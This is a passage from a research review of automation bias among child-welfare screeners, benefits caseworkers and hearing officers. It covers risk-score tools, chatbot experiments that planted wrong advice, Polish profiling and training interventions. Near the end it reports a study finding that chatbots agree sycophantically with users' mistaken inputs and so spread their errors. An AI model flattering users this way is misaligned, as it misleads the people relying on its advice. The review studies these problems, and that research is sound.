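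In their second paper, Fogliato and colleagues compared wrongly flagged families with similar unflagged families, because comparing wrong flags with right ones also doesn't show whether a flag causes unnecessary investigations. Their estimate implies that a wrong flag multiplied the odds of an investigation by about two and a half. The p-value was .02, which many researchers would call significant, but Fogliato and colleagues had set a stricter threshold of .01 and reported the result as inconclusive. Investigations of wrongly flagged families were also less likely to lead to services.

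Fogliato and colleagues call this a hint of automation bias, and that caution seems right for 41 cases. It appears where disagreeing took the most effort, since only overriding the flag required a supervisor's approval. Staff may have believed the flag, or they may have doubted it and decided the case wasn't worth arguing about.

### How staff learn the tool's limits

Cheng and colleagues visited the office in July 2021, when staff were using a second version of the tool, and observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors. One screener was reviewing a family that had used public mental-health services more than 50 times. The screener predicted a high score before running the tool, and it returned a 20. The screener still wanted to screen the family out because the child was already in custody and an investigation would have achieved nothing.

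Another screener was handling a report that a mother was withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine. An earlier report had made a similar allegation. The tool rated the family low-risk, but the screener planned to override the rating because the allegation was serious.

Nine of the 13 staff said, based on such cases, that the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services and too low if they had little. One pointed out that when a family pays for private therapy, the county has no record of it. Staff also used the records selectively. GroupLens' blog post about the study, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), describes a worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs of drug use and dismissed a ten-year-old prison term as irrelevant.

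Some of these beliefs may be wrong. The county says that receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45 per cent of families. A supervisor suggested that other records, which poor families are more likely to have, could still raise their scores. Staff who learn about a tool only by watching its scores have no good way to check such beliefs.

In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) found that child-welfare workers' reliance on a risk-scoring tool depended on what the workers knew about a family beyond the model's data, how they rated the tool's abilities against their own, and what pressures their organisation put on them. It also depended on whether workers realised that the tool was predicting something other than what they had to decide.

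The Allegheny tool estimates what will happen over two years, but a screener must also judge whether a child is safe now. A screener, like Virginia's sentencing judges, can therefore override a score without doubting the prediction.

### The racial gap

Cheng and colleagues also asked whether staff narrowed the racial gap that the tool alone would have produced. They imagined a policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more, which the county has never done. After they finished the paper, the county sent them corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The table gives the corrected figures for cases where staff had a choice.

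| Share of children screened in | Black | White | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

With staff making the decisions, the gap was about the same as before the tool was introduced. The tool alone would have made it much wider.

The hypothetical policy would also have investigated more of these children than staff did, about 59 per cent compared with about 47 per cent on the corrected figures. Fogliato and colleagues made a fairer comparison by having the tool select the same total number of cases as staff did. The tool would then have selected 66 per cent of cases involving Black children and 51 per cent of the others, a gap of 15 points. Staff selected 62 and 53 per cent, so their gap was still smaller, at 9 points.

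Cheng and colleagues credit the smaller gap to staff looking at the whole case and correcting for the tool's flaws. Their original counts, from before the data correction, suggest a simpler explanation. Of the children the tool would have investigated, staff screened out 31 per cent of Black children and 35 per cent of white children. Of those it would have left alone, staff investigated 45 per cent of Black children and 40 per cent of white children. For the same recommendation from the tool, staff were therefore slightly more likely to investigate a Black child than a white child.

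The overall gap shrank anyway because more Black children had high scores and staff followed the scores only loosely. If staff had ignored the tool and drawn lots, there would have been no gap. Fogliato and colleagues likewise found no sign that staff treated the score differently by race. They also found that Black children were more likely to be investigated at any given level of risk, before and after the tool's launch. A supervisor told Cheng and colleagues that the smaller gap was "not the intention, just the outcome".

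The corrected data also reversed a result about accuracy. In the original analysis, the tool alone would have been right for 51.0 per cent of children, and staff were right for 46.5 per cent. The corrected figures are 48.4 per cent for the tool and 50.4 per cent for staff. Stapleton and colleagues now think neither can be called more accurate, partly because an investigation changes what happens to the child afterwards.

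Researchers still disagree about the tool's effect on racial gaps. Rittenhouse and co-authors (2026) found that it reduced the gaps between Black and white children in investigations and in removals from home, and that children in both groups probably benefited. Fogliato and colleagues found no change in the gap in investigations. The county did not randomise use of the tool, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. The data correction also showed how much some results depend on which cases are included.

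### A randomised trial in Colorado

A Colorado county did randomise access to a similar tool, built by some of the same designers. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) covers 4,681 children whose families came to the county's attention between November 2020 and March 2022. A computer randomly decided whether staff could see each household's score. The score, again from 1 to 20, predicted whether the county would remove the child from home within two years.

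Teams of about five people met each weekday morning. They read out the whole allegation, looked at the score if there was one, and talked until they agreed on a decision. Using the tool was optional, but the teams recorded scores in their notes in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could. Before the trial, staff had worked through examples in which the score should not decide the outcome. For instance, a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse needs an investigation whatever the score.

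Grimon and Mills then used statewide hospital records to build an index of harm from six kinds of visit that can indicate abuse or neglect. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose scores staff could see (p = .046). Hospital visits for injuries fell by 21 per cent, from about 0.17 to 0.13 per child (p = .068).

These results are promising but tentative. Grimon and Mills chose the six measures before the trial, but not the index that combines them. The effect on the index is only just significant at the 5 per cent level, and none of the six measures shows a significant effect on its own. The trial showed no clear effect on repeat reports or removals from home, but it was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals.

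Staff who saw the scores did not investigate more families, and they were not noticeably more likely to investigate families with high scores, as they would have been if they had deferred to the tool. Yet they seem to have made better choices about which families to investigate. Investigators found injuries in about 11 per cent of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, compared with 6 per cent when it had not. The children whom teams screened out also came to slightly less harm when the team had seen a score.

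Grimon and Mills think the score helped by summarising a family's history, which left the team more time to discuss what had changed. With a score available, notes were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, with a similar increase for words such as "new" or "prior". The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the Allegheny tool may similarly have made staff pay more attention to family history in general. But Grimon and Mills's trial cannot rule out that any number on the screen would have had the same effect, since nobody saw a deliberately wrong score.

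The trial provides weaker evidence on race. Without the tool, Black children with below-median scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with such scores. With the tool, the rates were similar. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had little more than 20 children.

### Other agencies and language models

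Los Angeles County and Illinois dropped predictive tools from private companies after brief trials because of high error rates and secrecy about how the tools worked, as Cheng and colleagues recount. Los Angeles later began to introduce a new model from the team behind Allegheny's. Oregon dropped its tool in 2022, while the Colorado county made its tool available for all families when the trial ended. A 2021 survey by the American Civil Liberties Union, cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), found that 26 states had considered predictive analytics. That count is five years old and doesn't show how many states used the tools.

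The second version of Allegheny's tool, introduced in November 2018, dropped data on public assistance and added birth records. It also added a low-risk label that makes screening out the default, which a supervisor can override. This default creates a new opportunity for omission errors. The wrong-score study covers only the first version of the tool.

Some researchers have started testing language models on caseworkers' notes. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian agency that wanted to know why some cases stayed open so long. They used Llama 3.1, an older open model, to find notes about a family's progress towards agreed goals, and checked its answers against their own labels. The model could help show where work had stalled, but it failed on questions that needed a social worker's judgment.

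The comparison measures the model's mistakes, not whether caseworkers would catch them. Mistakes in a summary could be harder to catch than a wrong risk score. A caseworker can check a score against the file, but if she reads the summary instead of the file, she won't see what it left out.

### What kept deference low

The most plausible reason is that staff in both counties had information from outside the model. They knew the allegation before they decided and could look up the family's history. But judges also have information that their tools lack, and most of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did no better than chance when they overrode an algorithm. The difference may lie in the kind of mistake. The fault in Allegheny's tool left out facts that were still in the records, so anyone who opened the file could find them. When a tool uses complete and correct data but still gives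 a family the wrong score, there is no missing fact to find.

Training may have helped, though neither county had an untrained group for comparison. Many of Allegheny's staff had learned to make screening decisions before the tool existed. The Colorado county's staff had practised with cases where the score was a poor guide, and at the end of the trial their supervisors still remembered that the score only summarised a family's history.

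Supervision could have either reduced or increased automation bias. Allegheny's staff often discussed difficult cases with colleagues, and Colorado's teams had to agree on a decision, so someone could raise a fact that others had missed. But the only sign of automation bias appeared in Allegheny's flagged cases, where staff needed a supervisor's approval to override the tool.

Distrust probably played some part in Allegheny, since many staff thought the tool was unfair to families who rely on public services. Staff who distrusted every score and judged each call themselves could have produced much of the pattern in the wrong-score study. But they did change their decisions when the tool arrived, so they weren't ignoring it. In Colorado, teams chose to look at the score in most cases and still did not defer to it, which suggests that people don't have to distrust a score to resist deferring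 to it.

Of the possible reasons screeners resisted wrong scores, their experience from before the tool is the most likely to stop applying. Ten years after the launch, many of Allegheny's screeners have probably never done the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether such staff would resist errors as well as their predecessors did. The county could test this by giving newer and longer-serving staff the same closed cases, with some of the scores deliberately wrong.

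## Benefits caseworkers and hearing officers

A question about benefits rules usually has a right answer, so researchers can plant wrong advice and count the mistakes it causes. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) did this with caseworkers who help people get food stamps through the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). Wrong suggestions from a chatbot led the caseworkers to get many questions wrong that they would otherwise have got right. The caseworkers also rejected a good deal of right advice. Records from real benefits offices are harder to interpret because agencies rarely publish how often the computer was wrong.

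### The food-stamp experiment

The 125 participants worked for nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. They advised people who wanted benefits but did not decide claims, which is the job of eligibility workers in government offices. Each participant answered 45 multiple-choice questions about imaginary clients. One was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, which depends on whether the client is elderly or disabled. The researchers based the questions on mistakes that auditors find in real food-stamp cases, and two experts in such audits confirmed the correct answer to each question.

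Thirty-one caseworkers, chosen at random, saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a suggestion with each question, which appeared gradually, as if a chatbot were typing it. The suggestions came from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two older OpenAI models, but the researchers decided how many would be wrong. Some caseworkers got 21 wrong suggestions out of 45, equivalent to a chatbot that is 53 per cent accurate. Others got none, and the rest got a number in between.

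| Accuracy of the chatbot | Caseworkers | Their average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49.0% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57.1% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73.2% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76.3% |

Even poor chatbots helped on average, and the best ones raised caseworkers' accuracy by 27 percentage points. The questions were hard, which left plenty of room for improvement, and caseworkers said only about half resembled situations they dealt with day to day.

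### When a wrong suggestion does most harm

The averages don't show what happened when the chatbot was wrong. The researchers had plausible wrong suggestions for 35 questions, so for those they compared the answers people gave when shown a right suggestion, a wrong one or none. They rated each question's difficulty by how well the unaided group had done on it.

| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Break-even accuracy |
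|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |

Wrong suggestions from the chatbot roughly halved caseworkers' accuracy over the 35 questions. Gosciak and colleagues report a fall of 18 percentage points, although their published averages differ by 19.5. Accuracy fell most on easy questions, from 75 to 29.7 per cent. That is a drop of about three-fifths, though they describe it as about two-thirds. Many caseworkers who would have known the answer gave a wrong one after reading the chatbot's.

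The last column is a calculation from the other three. It shows how accurate a chatbot must be on each kind of question before its right suggestions do more good than its wrong ones do harm:

Break-even accuracy = (U − W) ÷ (R − W)

Whether a chatbot helps depends on how often it is right and on how accurate caseworkers are without a suggestion, with a right one and with a wrong one. On hard questions, a chatbot that was right only 20 per cent of the time would still have helped, because unaided caseworkers did no better than guessing. On easy questions, it would have had to be right 81 per cent of the time to avoid lowering their accuracy. A mediocre chatbot can therefore do more harm in an office whose staff know the rules well than in an office full of beginners. Government eligibility workers have more training in food-stamp rules than the people in this experiment, so more of their questions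 are probably easy for them.

The figures for easy questions are shaky, though. There were only four of these questions, and the researchers used the same unaided answers both to decide which questions were easy and to measure unaided accuracy on them. For some questions, those answers may have come from as few as eight people. If 60 per cent of all caseworkers can answer a question, there is about a 30 per cent chance that at least six out of eight will get it right, which would make it look easy. The unaided score of 75 per cent is therefore probably too high, and so is the estimated harm. The result for all 35 questions does not have this problem.

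The wrong suggestions were also unusually persuasive, because experts had reviewed the models' wrong answers and the researchers kept the most plausible one for each question. Some of a real chatbot's mistakes will be easier to spot.

### Telling good advice from bad

After the test, caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). This is partly because more than half of those with a chatbot had one that was at least 96 per cent accurate, which left little difference to notice. But how often caseworkers agreed with their chatbot did not vary significantly with its quality either. If they had been able to recognise errors, they would have agreed less often with a chatbot that was wrong on 21 questions than with one that was never wrong.

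Caseworkers' years of experience made little difference to their accuracy. The best predictor of accuracy was a high opinion of the chatbot. That makes sense in this test, because even the worst chatbot was slightly more accurate than an unaided caseworker, so following it more often improved scores. The same habit would lower the score of a caseworker who was more accurate than the chatbot.

Caseworkers took a median of 37 seconds a question with the chatbot and 38 without it. The 37 seconds included reading the chatbot's suggestion, so they presumably spent less time working out the answer themselves. More than a third of participants failed a question meant to check that they were reading carefully, but they were not significantly less accurate than the others.

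The researchers also varied the imaginary client's age and gender on questions where these did not affect the correct answer. Neither made a significant difference to accuracy, with or without a chatbot. This is mildly reassuring about selective adherence, but the experiment did not vary ethnicity, and its questions had clear rules, which leave less room for stereotypes than judgments about who deserves help.

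### The underreliance plateau

Caseworkers' accuracy rose with the chatbot's until the chatbot was right about 80 per cent of the time. Beyond that point, they fell further behind as the chatbot improved, which Gosciak and colleagues call the "AI underreliance plateau". On hard questions, caseworkers' own judgment was about as good as a guess. With a perfect chatbot, they still got only 65 per cent of those questions right, because they rejected its answers to the rest.

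Some doubt was reasonable, because no one had told the caseworkers that the chatbot was perfect. But Gosciak and colleagues regard ignoring good advice as a much larger problem than following wrong advice. At the rates found for the 35 questions, caseworkers using a chatbot that is right on 85 of 100 questions would reject about 23 of its right answers. Its 15 wrong suggestions would lead them to get about three questions wrong that they would otherwise have got right.

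If a caseworker ignores a right suggestion from the chatbot, the client usually gets the answer she would have got anyway, but following a wrong suggestion may leave her worse off. If the caseworker wrongly tells her that she doesn't qualify, she may never apply. The agency then makes no decision and sends no notice, so she has nothing to appeal.

The researchers asked caseworkers not to consult Google or any other tool, so the experiment does not show how they would behave with a policy manual available. It also could not test whether a chatbot stops people from looking things up, which is central to automation bias. No group received the same suggestions from a human colleague, so the caseworkers may have followed wrong advice because they were unsure of the rules, regardless of where the advice came from.

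A field trial of a real chatbot does little to settle these questions. Nava, which develops technology for public services, built the chatbot, and its staff helped to run the trial. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a 14-week pilot in which 61 caseworkers at six Los Angeles organisations could use the chatbot. About 65 per cent did, sending an average of 14 prompts each, and use fell over time. An average of one prompt a week is too few to show whether people stop checking a tool as they get used to it.

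Chen and colleagues also say that the chatbot improves accuracy by 40 per cent. That seems to be the relative gain from the experiment, where suggestions added 21 percentage points to a base of 49 per cent. The researchers had set the accuracy of those suggestions, so the figure does not measure Nava's own product. When Gosciak and colleagues tested Nava's chatbot, it got 85 per cent of multiple-choice questions right but only 76 per cent when it had to answer in its own words, as it would for a caseworker.

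### Polish job centres

Counsellors in Polish job centres had to decide cases as well as give advice, and they almost never changed the computer's result. From 2014 to 2019, a program sorted unemployed people into three profiles by scoring the answers to 24 questions. It took eight answers from existing records, and the counsellor filled in the other 16 during an interview and could then accept or change the profile. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help, such as training and subsidised work. Those in the third profile, about a third of the total, could get almost none.

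*Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, found that Polish counsellors changed 0.58 per cent of the computer's profiles. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022), a later study by the same researchers, put the share at below 4 per cent. Even 4 per cent is far lower than the rate for Dane County's judges, who departed from the recommendation in about a quarter of cases.

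The low rate does not mean that counsellors trusted the program. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in an official evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted it changed. About half of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so at least that many knew how. With an average of 234 unemployed people per counsellor in 2014, a rate of 0.58 per cent is one or two changes each.

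Staff had practical reasons not to change a profile. They had to type a justification for any change, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded all changes. AlgorithmWatch adds that most staff lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned the decision. The average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, according to ministry statistics from December 2014, so justifying a change could easily take as long as the interview.

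Some counsellors used their own judgment before the computer produced a result. The question about what made it hard for someone to find work had 22 possible answers, and homelessness was not among them. For a homeless client, one counsellor would choose "too much competition" or "lack of job search skills", depending on what she thought the real obstacle was. Others explained questions in their own words, or skipped those whose answers they thought they knew. Counsellors could therefore influence the profile in ways that the override rate would not capture. Colorado's eligibility workers did something similar when they entered fictitious data to get round errors in their software.

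This hidden discretion did not always help the client. One counsellor described making sure that, whatever the score, a homeless person ended up in the third profile, which offered the least help. The ministry's handbook also suggested changing a profile when a person's attitude did not seem to match their answers. That encouraged staff to check whether clients were misleading them, when they also needed to check the program. The ministry advised counsellors not to show clients the questionnaire, so the person most likely to notice a wrong entry couldn't see it.

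The ministry also cannot defend the low override rate as justified reliance on a good tool. Officials adjusted the scoring formula so that about 60 per cent of people would fall into the second profile and 20 per cent into each of the others, and later raised the target for the second profile to 70 per cent. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, conclude that the formula failed basic methodological standards. The data about unemployed people were unreliable, and the designers fitted the formula to their prior assumptions. The program never properly measured what people needed, so researchers have no set of correct profiles with which to calculate over-reliance.

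*How context matters* (2025), another study of the Polish system, argues that research on human oversight has concentrated on the limits of people's thinking and neglected their working conditions. It groups the influences on oversight under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The Polish evidence supports this criticism, because teaching counsellors about automation bias would not have given them longer interviews or added homelessness to the list of answers.

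### Systems that flag claims for review

Several American states and the British government are using or testing software that flags benefits claims for staff to check. A flag requires less of an official than a Polish profile did, because she can open the file and still judge the claim herself. She defers to the software if she then refuses a correct claim because it was flagged, or approves a faulty one because it was not.

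American states have a new financial reason to use these systems. From October 2027, a state that gets at least 6 per cent of its food-stamp payments wrong, by value, must pay part of the cost of the benefits. The national error rate was 10.62 per cent in the 2025 financial year, according to Blake's Newsweek article *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. That rate includes overpayments and underpayments but not wrongful refusals of eligible people, which are measured separately.

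The way the main error rate is calculated could affect how officials respond to flags. An official who dismisses a correct flag may leave a payment error that counts against the state, but refusing an eligible family because of a false flag does not raise the rate. A state could therefore improve its figures while its staff became worse at recognising the computer's mistakes.

Michigan's system uses AI and fixed rules to check for errors before staff approve a case. A state official told legislators in March 2026 that it had found $150,000 in potential payment errors. Blake links that sum to 17,500 reviews over three months, which would be less than $9 a review. The state has not disclosed how often the system flags a correct case, so these figures are not enough to judge how well staff handle false flags. According to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP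 payments* (2026), the Michigan branch of the American Civil Liberties Union has asked for records on the system.

Nevada gives each case a monthly risk score so that staff can start with the cases most likely to contain an error. SAS (2026), the company that supplies the software, says caseworkers found $130,000 in monthly overpayments in the first two months. It gives no figure for underpayments or for high-risk cases that turned out to be correct. According to Blake, the state says the system has not led to wrongful denials or delays. To verify this, someone would have to recheck a sample of the decisions without seeing the scores. West Virginia has bought the same software, and Florida's legislature has approved $4 million for its own system.

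Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia all say their systems assist staff and do not replace them. If so, staff have the authority to decide, but so did Polish counsellors.

How much these systems help depends partly on how reviewers respond to them, which designers may have to guess. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) used federal audit data to simulate two kinds of tool. One gives each case a risk score and leaves reviewers to look for the error. The other, a hypothetical AI system, points to a specific discrepancy, such as a wage that does not match the pay slip. In the simulation, using risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as combining them with AI flags.

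No reviewers took part in the simulation, so it relied on assumptions: four in five flags were right, checking one took five minutes, and reviewers corrected 80 per cent of the real errors flagged to them. For every 100 flags, they would therefore fix 64 errors. Twenty of the 100 flags would be false, and in the design Chohlas-Wood describes, reviewers dismiss them. If reviewers instead accepted half of the false flags, the tool would still reduce errors overall, but ten households would get the wrong benefit because of it.

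The combined approach's procedure also causes some omission errors. When a case has a flag, reviewers check only what the AI flagged. The AI is assumed to miss income that the claimant never reported, since the documents would probably contain no trace of it. A reviewer who follows the procedure exactly could correct a small mistake in the rent and approve a case with a much larger one in the income. Limiting the check saves time and may be worth it, but it would be unfair to blame the reviewer's psychology for the errors she misses as a result.

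Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine-learning model that selects Universal Credit claims for review, as reported in IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. Universal Credit is the country's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. The department says a member of staff will always make the decision. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says 21 per cent of the reviews find a payment error.

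Staff find no error in about four cases out of five, which suggests that they don't treat selection for review as proof that something is wrong. However, that figure covers reviews in general, not only those chosen by the new model. It also doesn't show whether the errors staff found were real, or how many they missed. The department keeps some of the selection criteria confidential, which makes it harder for a claimant to explain whatever made her claim look suspicious.

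### Hearing officers

None of the experiments described so far tested hearing officers, so Citron's claim that they presume the computer is right is still an inference from how other people behave. The evidence from caseworkers only partly supports it. In the food-stamp experiment, caseworkers abandoned answers they would probably have got right alone, so knowing the rules may not be enough protection. But they had less than a minute per question on average and nobody to contradict the chatbot, whereas a hearing officer hears from a claimant who is there to argue that the decision is wrong.

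Rulings on Australia's Robodebt scheme show that adjudicators can reject a computer's result. To find people who had been overpaid benefits, the scheme compared their yearly income in tax records with the income they had reported each fortnight. When the two did not match, it often spread the yearly figure evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned $13,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits with no income would average $500 a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden $500 every fortnight while she was claiming. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, including the law professor Terry Carney, rejected debts calculated this way because an average cannot show what a person earned in a particular fortnight.

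These rulings show that hearing officers do not always defer, but they do not show how common deference is. Estimating that would also require the cases in which members upheld a wrong debt and those of people who paid without appealing. The mistake was also unusually easy to see, because it was in a simple calculation that a tribunal member could redo by hand. She also had a legal reason to reject the debt, since the government had not proved it. An officer who gets a risk score based on hundreds of variables, or the words "Eligibility Denied", has nothing comparable to check.

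Polish judges also rejected a rule rather than an individual score. Unemployed people had no formal way to appeal against a profile, so often only the counsellor could correct it. A constitutional challenge ended the system. In 2018, the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament should have specified by statute which personal data the program could use, instead of leaving this to the government. Adjudicators may be better at catching a program that applies the wrong rule than one that applies the right rule to a wrong fact, but two examples are too few to establish this.

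How far an officer should trust a program depends on how often it is wrong in the cases she hears. Michigan's earlier unemployment fraud system, MiDAS, wrongly accused about 40,000 people in its first two years. According to Blake, the state later reviewed 22,000 of the system's fraud findings and found no fraud in 93 per cent of them. An officer who reversed all of those findings without reading the files would have been right far more often than one who upheld them all. She could not have known this from a single claimant's file, which doesn't show how the other cases turned out.

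In 2024, Nevada planned to use AI in the hearing process itself, with a Google model drafting rulings in unemployment appeals for a human referee to check. The Australian tribunal members treated the computer's figure as one side's claim and asked whether the evidence supported it, but a referee with a draft starts from a finished decision and has to notice what is wrong or missing. If the draft leaves out part of the claimant's testimony, it may still read well, and the referee will find the gap only if she remembers the testimony or checks the record. Checking the record in every case would use up much of the time the draft was supposed to save.

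## What training achieves

Training might teach referees to look for gaps in drafted rulings. Citron wanted agencies to train hearing officers about automation bias, citing an aviation experiment as evidence that training works. Researchers have since tried several kinds of training on students, doctors and consultants. Some of it reduced the errors it targeted, at least for a few hours, but there is much less evidence that it made people better at telling right advice from wrong.

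Training can take four forms, each of which should work in a different way:

- Telling people about automation bias should make them check recommendations they would otherwise have accepted.
- Teaching them how the system works and where it fails should show them which recommendations to check.
- Letting them meet the system's errors in practice sessions should make the risk seem real and weaken the trust that builds up when a program is usually right.
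- Giving them feedback on their own practice decisions should show them when they were wrong to accept advice and when they were wrong to reject it.

Training could just make people more sceptical of all advice, and several of the experiments on it did not measure how often people rejected correct advice.

### Telling people about the bias

Citron's proposal draws on an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000. They compared two-person crews with people working alone and varied the instructions. Training people about automation bias and the errors it causes reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Citron's summary, that people who learn about the bias scrutinise a system's suggestions more closely, therefore accounts only for the commission errors.

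Training may help people catch wrong recommendations more than problems the program misses, likely because a recommendation on the screen gives them something to check. When the program misses a problem, nothing appears to remind them of what they learned. At a hearing, the claimant may point out the problem, but a caseworker handling a first application often has nobody to do that.

The content of the training may also matter. In two parallel studies, one with students and one with professional pilots, automation bias persisted even after explicit training to verify what the automation did. The training that reduced commission errors covered the bias itself and the mistakes it causes. Agencies therefore have a reason to explain how people come to follow wrong advice, instead of only telling staff to check everything.

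Skitka and colleagues also found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss an event the computer had not announced, and as likely to follow a wrong instruction. Adding a second reviewer may therefore achieve little unless, as in Colorado's child-welfare teams, each person can bring up different facts.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. This is compatible with the crew experiment if "prevented" means "eliminated". Even a partial reduction in commission errors would be worthwhile, since a lesson on the bias costs little.

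The fall in commission errors could also reflect general distrust. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), which reviews research on how people respond to chatbot mistakes, describes one intervention that made people more sceptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of specific false claims. Similarly, an official may acknowledge that computers make mistakes and still accept a wrong benefit amount.

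### Teaching how the system works

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a written lesson with 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Nineteen read about how ChatGPT predicts text, its limits and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real mistakes. The other 17 read only a general introduction. The full lesson took about four minutes.

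All the students then worked through eight maths puzzles, each with a ChatGPT recommendation they could accept or reject. Four of the recommendations were wrong in ways a careful reader could spot. One gave somebody's age as 6, although the puzzle allowed only 3, 8, 12 or 14.

| | Full lesson | Introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted (over-reliance) | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Right recommendations rejected (under-reliance) | 36.8% | 19.1% |
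| Error detection (d′) | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Readiness to agree (c; lower means readier) | −0.15 | −0.51 |

The last two rows are approximate because they come from applying the signal-detection formulas to group averages. Students who had the lesson accepted slightly fewer wrong recommendations, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .236, even on a one-sided test). They also rejected nearly twice as many correct ones (p = .025). The lesson seems to have made them less willing to accept advice and, if anything, worse at telling right advice from wrong.

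A shift like this would cause more errors than it prevented in an office with a fairly accurate tool. If officials reacted the same way to a program that is right in 85 of 100 yes-or-no cases, they would catch about one more wrong recommendation and reject about 15 more right ones.

Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson caused a general aversion to ChatGPT, because aversion should also have reduced over-reliance. Their sample is too small to rule out such an aversion. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in over-reliance, calculated from the published averages, runs from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13, so over-reliance may have fallen by as much as under-reliance rose.

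Students who had the lesson did not feel better informed about ChatGPT's limitations than the others, perhaps because they had already heard about them. They also spent no longer on their decisions. More time would not necessarily have helped, because students who spent longer on a recommendation tended to reject it more often, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers excluded five people who had read the lesson in under 30 seconds, which probably made the lesson look more effective than it would be in an ordinary class.

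Puppart and Aru write that other short texts have worked better. Chiang and Yin (2021) told people that an AI's performance drops on unfamiliar data, and over-reliance fell. Morrill and Noetel (2023) used a five-minute text on AI and reported that both over-reliance and under-reliance fell, as would be expected if people got better at detecting errors.

Training may work better when it shows people where to look for mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues report that descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people verify errors and rely on the system appropriately in three domains. A benefits agency could, for example, tell caseworkers that its software often misclassifies people who are staying with relatives. The agency would first have to audit the software to find such errors.

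### Longer courses and lessons in prompting

Longer training might work where a four-minute text does not. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop improved how middle-school pupils managed their use of a language model in a science task. However, the paper claims only a short-term change in behaviour, and pupils who use a model more carefully may still fail to recognise its wrong answers. The result may also not apply to officials handling a caseload, whose work is very different from a school science task.

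People sometimes cite a trial with doctors as evidence that even long courses fail. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for the trial, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could choose to consult suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o, now an old model). About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician.

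Half of the doctors received suggestions containing deliberate errors for three of the six patients. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for those with error-free suggestions. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected scores only on those three patients, the gap on them was about 28 points.

The trial shows that trained doctors can still be misled, but it could not measure what the training achieved because every doctor had taken the course. The gap in scores between the groups also overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions. The comparison group received correct suggestions, which probably raised its scores, and no group worked without ChatGPT.

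Many courses on language models concentrate on prompting, meaning how to phrase a request. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied conversations in which people brought their own mistaken rankings to a chatbot. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, a fault known as sycophancy, so the users' errors spread into the chatbot's answers and left the users with worse results. A lesson in prompting and AI literacy reduced the direct copying of wrong rankings and improved the advice, but it did not stop users' errors from spreading. A caseworker who wrongly tells a chatbot that her client is not homeless, and then asks what he qualifies for, could get advice that repeats her mistake.

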